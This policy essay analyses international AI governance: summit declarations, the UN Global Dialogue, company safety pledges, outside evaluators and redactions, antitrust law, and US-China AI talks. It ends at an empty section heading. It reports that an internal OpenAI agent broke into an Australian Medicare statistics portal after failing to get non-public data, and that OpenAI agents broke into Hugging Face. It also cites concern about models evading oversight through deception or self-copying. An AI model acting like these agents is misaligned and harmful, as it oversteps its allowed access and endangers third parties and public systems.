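In May 2024 the leaders of the same ten countries and the EU signed a declaration in Seoul, where companies also made safety commitments. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day, with the most specific safety language of any summit text. China signed neither. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both texts. The ministers wrote that a model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped private groups make chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to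 work with companies to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

The statement that 61 countries and regional blocs signed in Paris in February 2025 contained no such thresholds. France had widened the agenda well beyond safety, and the signatories, including China and India, pledged an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain and the United States refused for different reasons, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. RUSI's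 *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reads the British refusal sympathetically, as a sign that Britain was willing to defend what Bletchley had begun.

The February 2026 summit in New Delhi was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries that endorsed the summit's declaration, including the United States, China, Russia, Britain, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety", "risk" or "frontier". The closest thing to a warning is a remark that it remains important to understand AI's "potential security aspects". A draft from nine days earlier, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), was already almost identical, so the leaders did not bargain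 the warnings away at the summit itself.

| Text | Signatories | United States | China | Main dangers named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Catastrophic harm, misuse, loss of control |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Chemical and biological weapons, evading human oversight |
| Paris, 2025 | 61 countries and blocs | Refused | Signed | Risks to reliable information |
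| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Signed | Signed | None specifically |

Signing any of these texts had almost no downside for a government, so a signature is weak evidence of what the government intends. The refusals in Paris are stronger evidence because they brought some bad publicity.

### Breadth against content

The safety language disappeared as the list of signatories grew, partly because unanimous agreement is less likely among more governments. If each government independently had a 98% chance of accepting a given sentence about catastrophic risk, a group of 10 would all accept it 82% of the time, a group of 28 would do so 57% of the time, and a group of 90 would do so 16% of the time. The decline would be less steep in practice because governments often follow their allies, but a host who wants everyone's signature still has to delete whatever any government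 firmly objects to.

The number of signatories can't be the whole explanation, though. Governments warned of catastrophe at Bletchley even though the United States and China both signed, and the Seoul ministers were more specific with only one country fewer. A bigger change came in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office and his government began opposing most AI regulation. It refused to sign the Paris text, then signed the New Delhi one, which had much less substance. The hosts also mattered, since India wanted a summit about development.

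One objector can block an agreement under the Biological Weapons Convention, but at a summit the other countries can sign without it. The host can therefore choose whether to remove disputed wording or lose a signatory. For frontier AI, losing the United States or China matters far more than losing dozens of other countries. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to UN scientific panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. A strict text signed by those two alone would cover most of the problem. Other countries would still have a claim to be heard, because an accident could harm them too, and a few of them make the chips and chip-making equipment that both rivals need.

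### The UN Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in 2025 so that all governments could discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts it at over 4,200 people from nearly 170 states.

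The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, saw views converging in four areas, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI can help countries develop, provided they weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Large gaps in computing power, data and skills call for investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
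- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to coordinate.

Few governments would object to any of this. The co-chairs did not list safety as a separate area of convergence, even though one of the four main sessions was about safe and trustworthy AI. Secretary-General Guterres had also opened the meeting with safety as the first of his four priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

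The consultations before the meeting help explain why. Over six months the co-chairs received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building means help with the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Respondents chose to take part, so this was not a survey of world opinion. Still, the governments' ranking makes sense because most of them have no frontier developers to regulate and could gain a lot from cheaper computing power. Chatham House adds that worry about losing access to American or Chinese technology has made many countries less keen on strict rules.

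Governments also disagreed about human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their statements on international human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. EJIL: Talk! found that universal access to AI was the only recurring theme on which states might make commitments.

### Who had influence

Poorer states had more influence on the agenda than at any earlier AI meeting except perhaps New Delhi. Two of the co-chairs' four points are largely about these states' needs. Aneja and Gupta (2026), who work at an Indian research organization, report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. They also credit the co-chairs with asking participants how the Dialogue should work. They add that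 nobody knows how far the UN will use the answers, and that the discussions largely left out war and domestic surveillance.

Companies had better access to leaders in smaller groups. In June 2026 the French president brought executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies. In July the UN's telecommunications agency launched a commission of about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Its first priority is to get 2.2 billion more people online, which would also give these companies new customers.

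Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such forums are formally open to everyone, but states still set the agenda, negotiate the texts and carry them out. This is true of the texts, but it understates companies' power over what the texts leave out, because developers still decide what to build when governments sign a declaration that sets no limits.

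### What remains before May 2027

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Their task is harder than that of the previous co-chairs, who only had to summarize the discussion. They must hold negotiations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These understandings will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Dialogue.

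The first co-chairs reported that governments still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, which is nearly everything the new co-chairs have to settle. They also have little time, because the General Assembly has authorized only this one further session, whereas members of the scientific panel have three years.

### What Washington and Beijing say they want

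American officials say that AI will bring prosperity if governments don't overregulate it. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also told other countries that relying on cheap technology from authoritarian states "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", DW reported. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty. Under an order of June 2026, the American government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to some models before release, but compliance is voluntary and the order rules out any licensing requirement.

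Chinese officials present AI as an "international public good" that all countries should share and help to govern through the UN. President Xi Jinping says China is answering the call of the Global South. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) develop this view more fully in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference with contributors from Chinese companies and several foreign universities. They call for a safety system centred on the UN and blame export controls and a "zero-sum game mindset" for weakening cooperation.

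Both positions suit the governments that hold them. American companies lead the market and would lose most from limits, and China is the main target of American chip controls. Chatham House argues that neither country can accept an enforceable agreement at present. The US government sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and the Chinese government will not let outsiders examine confidential models and training methods. If Chatham House is right, a better-drafted declaration would not help much.

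### Rival clubs

While the UN has tried to include everyone, smaller groups have formed around each power. In 2023, the G7 produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima process. Developers can volunteer to answer a questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers without verifying them. Officials updated the questionnaire in May 2026, but the G7 leaders left the process out of their declarations a month later.

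The network of AI safety institutes, which links the government bodies that test advanced models, grew out of the Seoul summit. Its founders promised to share testing methods and information about models' dangers, and members have tested models jointly. China did not sign the founding statement and is not a member, although Zeng runs an institute in Beijing that works on similar questions. There is a security reason to exclude a rival, because a test that shows how a model could help make a weapon may also show how to get that help. But the exclusion leaves American and Chinese testers without a regular official place to compare results. Britain and the United States have since dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

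Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. It began in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration and had 24 signatories by June 2026. Chatham House describes it as a coalition of shared interests rather than shared values, and notes that some scholars think such a coalition could last longer.

China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Unlike Pax Silica, it rests on a treaty (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026), but its stated aim of making AI "beneficial, safe and fair" commits members to little. Guterres attended and called it a "natural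 development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In Tanner and colleagues' notes from a meeting of policy experts later that month, speakers pointed out that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and called it more an exercise in appearances than a source of clear commitments.

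Clubs can build trust if their members work together in ways that show how each behaves. The safety institutes are the best candidates, because two governments that test a model together each learn how careful the other is. Pax Silica shows that joining isn't enough. After Washington put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

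Several experts at the July meeting feared that Pax Silica and the Shanghai organization would together deepen the world's division into two camps. The risk is real, especially if a club controls supplies its rival needs, because each new member then looks like a gain in the race. But distrust between the United States and China predates both clubs and probably did more to create them than they have done to increase it. The camps also overlap, since Kazakhstan has joined both. NATO and the Warsaw Pact were far more hostile to each other, yet in Stockholm they agreed to compulsory inspections. But they had a forum where both sides negotiated, and the UN Dialogue is the nearest equivalent for AI that includes almost everyone.

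### Are soft agreements worth having?

Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, argue for nonbinding agreements, often called soft law. Governments can adopt them without waiting years for a treaty. They bring in states that would refuse a binding text, and regular meetings let officials air differences and build confidence. States can also try out a commitment before making it law, as they did with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Wallach and colleagues propose an international system with five parts and think only the part with enforcement powers needs a treaty.

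Summits can produce agreements quickly. Governments agreed to form the network of safety institutes six months after Bletchley, whereas negotiators spent about six years on inspections for biological weapons without reaching an agreement. Regular contact between governments can also matter, as the follow-up meetings to the Helsinki agreement showed.

Critics reply that requiring everyone's agreement limits a text to provisions no one opposes. Chatham House makes this criticism of the UN's consensus method and suspects that serious rules will come only after a crisis. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), published by the NYU Center on International Cooperation, supports the Dialogue but concedes that its inclusiveness, which makes it legitimate, also makes agreement on substance harder.

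The record so far supports the critics' doubt that soft agreements are a first step toward firm ones. If they were, the summit texts should have become stricter over time, as the rules on military exercises did. The texts became stricter once, between Bletchley and Seoul, and have weakened since. The case for regular contact is stronger, because the safety institutes and the scientific reports have outlasted the political interest that created them.

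Experts at the July meeting doubted that the UN would achieve much without American and Chinese cooperation on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving models that anyone can download. The new co-chairs could start with a common definition of a serious AI incident. California and New York have already coordinated their definitions, and a shared one would not require any government to slow its developers down.

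## AI companies: safety pledges and information sharing under competition

None of the summit declarations limits what a developer may build, so most of the safety rules frontier developers follow are ones they wrote themselves or promised to follow. Each developer has to guess whether its competitors will keep their promises.

### Five conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety when, like AI companies, they gain from reaching the market first. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it. AI developers face less of this pressure. Their customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, regulators have trouble measuring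 the risk, and much of the harm from an accident could fall on people who never bought the product.

Askell and colleagues use the two-by-two game described earlier. A company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of safety work, and it can still compete on everything else. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely.

| Condition | In the game | Illustration |
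| --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | Higher q | A rival lets outsiders check its safety tests |
| Shared upside | Higher R | Customers buy more AI once they trust the whole industry |
| Low exposure | Higher S | A company that delays a model for testing loses few customers |
| Low advantage | Lower T | A company that skips tests gains only a brief lead |
| Shared downside | Lower P | A careless race would bring harsh rules for everyone |

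The conditions affect one another. When two companies are nearly tied, a little extra speed can put either one ahead, so each has more to gain by cutting corners and less reason to trust the other.

Legal liability can take the place of trust. In the earlier example with T = 5, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, a company gains 1 by racing whatever its rival does, so it will race however much it trusts its rival. Suppose courts make a company that races pay L on average. T then falls to 5 − L and P to 1 − L. Once L is above 1, each company does better by holding back whatever its rival does, so neither needs to trust the other.

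A company can't pay more in damages than it has. A one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of $10 billion. For a developer worth $500 billion, the expected cost is only $500 million, a twentieth of that. Askell and colleagues warn that companies may give too little weight to the worst risks for this reason.

They also concede that the game is too simple. Real companies do varying amounts of safety work rather than just cooperating or defecting, and if an agreement is vague, nobody can say exactly when a company has broken it.

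### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined later. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models to find flaws before release, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

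*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) uses a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score all sixteen companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, with an average a little over 50%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, meaning the researchers found no public evidence that they do so. A company may protect its weights well but not disclose how, because the details could help thieves.

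The researchers blamed much of this uncertainty on the design of the commitments. The wording was often vague, and the White House hadn't set up a way to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done. Two years later, outsiders still couldn't tell whether companies had kept many of the commitments.

The six highest scorers, with at least 60% each, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. Membership may have encouraged them to do more, but all six were also among the first seven companies to sign. Apple signed a year later and had less time to act.

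At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific promise, and four others joined them later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit the following February and to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The signatories included a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI.

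In 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded twelve AI companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Hardly any framework specified which model capabilities would make the company pause development. Low scores were likely because SaferAI applied the standards of much older industries. Its grades cover what the companies wrote, not whether their staff followed it.

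### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers have made their promises conditional on what their competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

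Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping its pledge to pause, which had been the centre of its policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

A company's promise to hold back only as long as its rivals do can be better than an absolute promise, because it gives the rivals something to lose by racing. But this works only if each company can see what the others are doing. OpenAI's clause allows only for loosening its rules, so if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

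### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed an accord with President Trump on "Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

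The accord contained four commitments but no dates. In early December the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets them out.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own group to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
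| End of December 2026 | Publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Put basic in-house standards for those safeguards into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping its promises |

These dates improve on the 2023 commitments because a missed deadline, such as having no auditor on 31 December, is unambiguous. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every deadline in the table and still release a model that its auditor considered dangerous. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 commitments, have not signed.

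Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, and that prospect may matter more than the accord itself. Companies that expect a law have a reason to take the audits seriously, just as American utilities took their industry inspectors more seriously after the regulator closed a plant. They also have a reason to do just enough to make a law look unnecessary.

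### What competitors tell each other

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that attackers could exploit, threats to their systems, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, a company that finds a trick for getting weapons advice out of its model can warn the others, whose models may have the same weakness.

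This kind of sharing requires little trust. Every member benefits from early warning because attackers move from one company's model to another's, and the warnings reveal little about how to build a better model. The Forum keeps the exchanges private, so outsiders can't judge how much its members tell each other.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help with simulated misuse such as planning attacks, but that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. OpenAI found that Anthropic's model Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models invent facts, while OpenAI's reasoning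 models refused fewer and gave more wrong answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic each let the other publish unflattering results about its models, which purely hostile rivals would not have done. But the stakes were low, because the tests covered models already on sale and neither company had to delay anything. Earlier that August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking terms that bar customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests, so the two companies kept this work separate from their commercial dispute.

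### Outside testers and their right to publish

Governments also test models before release, but usually only if the developer agrees. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has no legal power to make developers submit their models. A British minister told MPs in December 2026 that the institute continues to test the most capable models before release, and named Anthropic among the developers with which it has strong relationships (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Three months earlier, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

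Private evaluators gained much deeper access that autumn. In October Anthropic announced that it had started to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access like that of its own employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or had commercial value. Evaluators could study this material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic added that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

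Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has a large business helping clients use Claude, so its independence is more doubtful than METR's. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

The companies keep some control over what these evaluators publish.

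| Arrangement | What the company can do | What the evaluator can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR staff at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Require redaction of certain sensitive findings | Publish its risk assessments |
| METR's report on Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Disclose that Anthropic redacted material, and whether findings depended on it |
| OpenAI's four evaluators, announced November 2026 | Redact confidential information and request delays | Publish independently, within an agreed scope |

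EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported the first of these redaction powers. METR described the much broader power that applied to its November report.

### Redactions in METR's report on Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for the condition that Askell and colleagues call low advantage. If a developer's models help build their successors, a small lead can grow quickly, and a company has more to gain by skipping safety work.

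Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR assigned the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff to study how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, and METR took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

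METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

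Redaction had been a much smaller problem earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from a few exceptions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains the difference. The earlier report dealt with the danger of AI agents going rogue inside a company, while the November report dealt with how a company was getting ahead, which is what its competitors most want to know.

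METR has repeatedly criticized Anthropic in public, even though an evaluator with a desk at the company might be expected to go easy on it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but the reviewers thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

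Access also exposed a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public learned this only because an outsider could read both versions.

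In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. The company refused on 4 December. In its reply (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*), it accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off. Byrne asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December, and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

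Byrne has the better argument, because fear of helping competitors is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public but a much weaker reason to keep it from a committee that offers to hold it in confidence. Still, every additional reader increases the risk of a leak, so a government testing institute with secure computers might be a safer place for the evidence than an MP's office.

Publishing everything could also make the race worse, as happens in some models of AI races when developers learn more about each other's progress. A rival that read how Anthropic had doubled its pace might copy the method or cut its own safety work to keep up. But METR published the headline estimate, so competitors already know they have catching up to do.

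### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had earlier failed to get non-public data from a health agency. In the portal, it read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

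Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened after the breach, using almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister gave to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team, reviewing billions of earlier runs, had recorded the breach by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

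OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

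Competition doesn't explain the delay well, since news of the breach would have given rivals nothing to copy. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, but its own explanation is also believable, because security teams often prefer to finish an investigation before reporting a breach.

Each part of the delay would need a different remedy. OpenAI might have found the breach in less than 55 days if it had monitored its agents more closely. A reporting deadline would have shortened the 29 days that followed. An incident channel, a standing line for urgent warnings, would have saved most of the time the email sat unread and probably some of the nine days.

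A reporting law would have to define incidents broadly to cover a case like the Medicare breach. Since January 2026, California has required developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery. But losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the breach probably fell outside the law. The reports also go to California's emergency services office, not to a foreign government. Australia plans its own AI safety legislation for 2027.

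### Competition law

Rival AI companies that agree to slow development may be breaking the law. American and European antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a joint decision to delay new models closely resembles such an agreement. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

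The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. When one company warns another of a flaw, each still decides for itself how to respond. American courts usually weigh the benefits of such exchanges against any harm to competition. An agreement to limit the size of models or set a release date is much harder to defend.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pause related work and notify other developers, who also pause until adequate safeguards are in place. The developers could do this voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, or hire a common auditor and promise to pause if any of their models fails. Governments could also require pauses by law. The signed agreement carries the most obvious antitrust risk, while companies that pause because a law requires it are not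 colluding.

Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of technical talks between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had used such talks to avoid competing on cleaner diesel exhausts. All three had the technology to do better than the law required. AI companies that met to agree on safety standards could likewise settle on low ones.

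Uncertainty about the law may be enough to discourage cooperation. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the Frontier Model Forum to warn each other about Chinese companies copying their models, but were sharing less than they might have because they were unsure what antitrust rules allowed.

Congress could create an antitrust exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberthreats. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 to organize the supply of medical equipment. An exemption for AI could cover incident reports, shared tests and pauses after a failed test, but exclude prices, customers and hiring. A government official could attend the meetings to discourage the kind of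 deal the carmakers made.

Competition law mainly obstructs private agreements between rivals, the kind of restraint that depends most on trust. It doesn't prevent a company from pausing alone or a government from making every company pause. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic blamed antitrust law when it loosened its safety policy, so an antitrust exemption alone would probably not have prevented those changes.

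### Reputation, liability and law

Supporters of voluntary systems can point out that AI companies deal with the same customers, officials and researchers year after year. Askell and colleagues note that cooperation is easier in repeated games, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. Companies can also change voluntary rules quickly. Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment in September 2026 and announced employee-like access for METR's staff the next month, though no law required either step.

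AI companies' safety promises can have legal weight even without a new AI law. American consumer protection law prohibits companies from deceiving their customers, so a developer that advertises a safety practice and doesn't follow it risks a lawsuit. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because vague promises are hard to enforce this way.

The opposing case starts from the fact that the companies have done best at keeping promises that demanded little of them, such as publishing documents and warning each other about attackers. When a promise might have required a company to stop while its rivals continued, OpenAI allowed itself an exception and Anthropic dropped its pledge. Askell and colleagues suggest that self-regulation worked better in American nuclear power than in the chemical industry, perhaps because nuclear power had a government regulator that could impose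 real sanctions.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, British MPs began asking whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, put that question to the minister for AI and asked whether he was considering legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

A law can make companies keep their voluntary promises. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Fines of that size give companies some reason to comply, but they would hardly affect a decision about a major model. If following the framework would cause a delay costing $5 billion, the maximum fine for a single violation would be 0.02% of that cost. The company also writes the framework itself and can revise it.

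Some of the pressure for stronger law now comes from the companies. According to White's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers in September to "pace the frontier". In an essay in early December he proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. A company that wants to go slower has good reason to want such a law, because it would slow the company's American competitors too. It would not slow Chinese developers unless China adopted a similar limit.

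## The United States–China dialogue on AI

The US government would more readily accept a speed limit on American AI research if China adopted one too, but the two governments are a long way from negotiating such limits. They first held official talks on AI in May 2024. Since then they have agreed to keep talking and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The American side says they have also agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions.

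### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call it a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted from the risks of AI to politics and trade. Such delegations have trouble addressing each other's concerns, since engineers can't promise to lift chip controls and diplomats usually can't explain how their country tests models for weapons knowledge. The two sides did not meet in this format again while President Biden was in office.

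In Lima that November, Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its own restraint depend on the other's. The diplomats negotiated when and where to announce the policy, not whether to follow it. A government that let software decide on a nuclear launch would gain little and would run a greater risk of accidental war, so each prefers to keep humans in charge whatever the other does, and neither has to trust the other. The statement is therefore weak evidence that they could agree to give up something they value.

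### Beijing, May 2026

Talks resumed because of a new American model, Claude Mythos. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it to the public. Criminals with a similar model could attack banks or power grids in either country.

President Trump met Xi in Beijing five weeks later. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef and soybeans but does not mention AI. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

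The leaders also promised a relationship of "strategic stability", but Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* shows that they meant different things by it. Americans often use the phrase to mean reducing the risk of conflict. China's foreign minister included respect for China's "core interests", above all Taiwan. On the Chinese reading, an American arms sale to Taiwan could breach the understanding that the AI talks are part of.

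### Washington and Shenzhen

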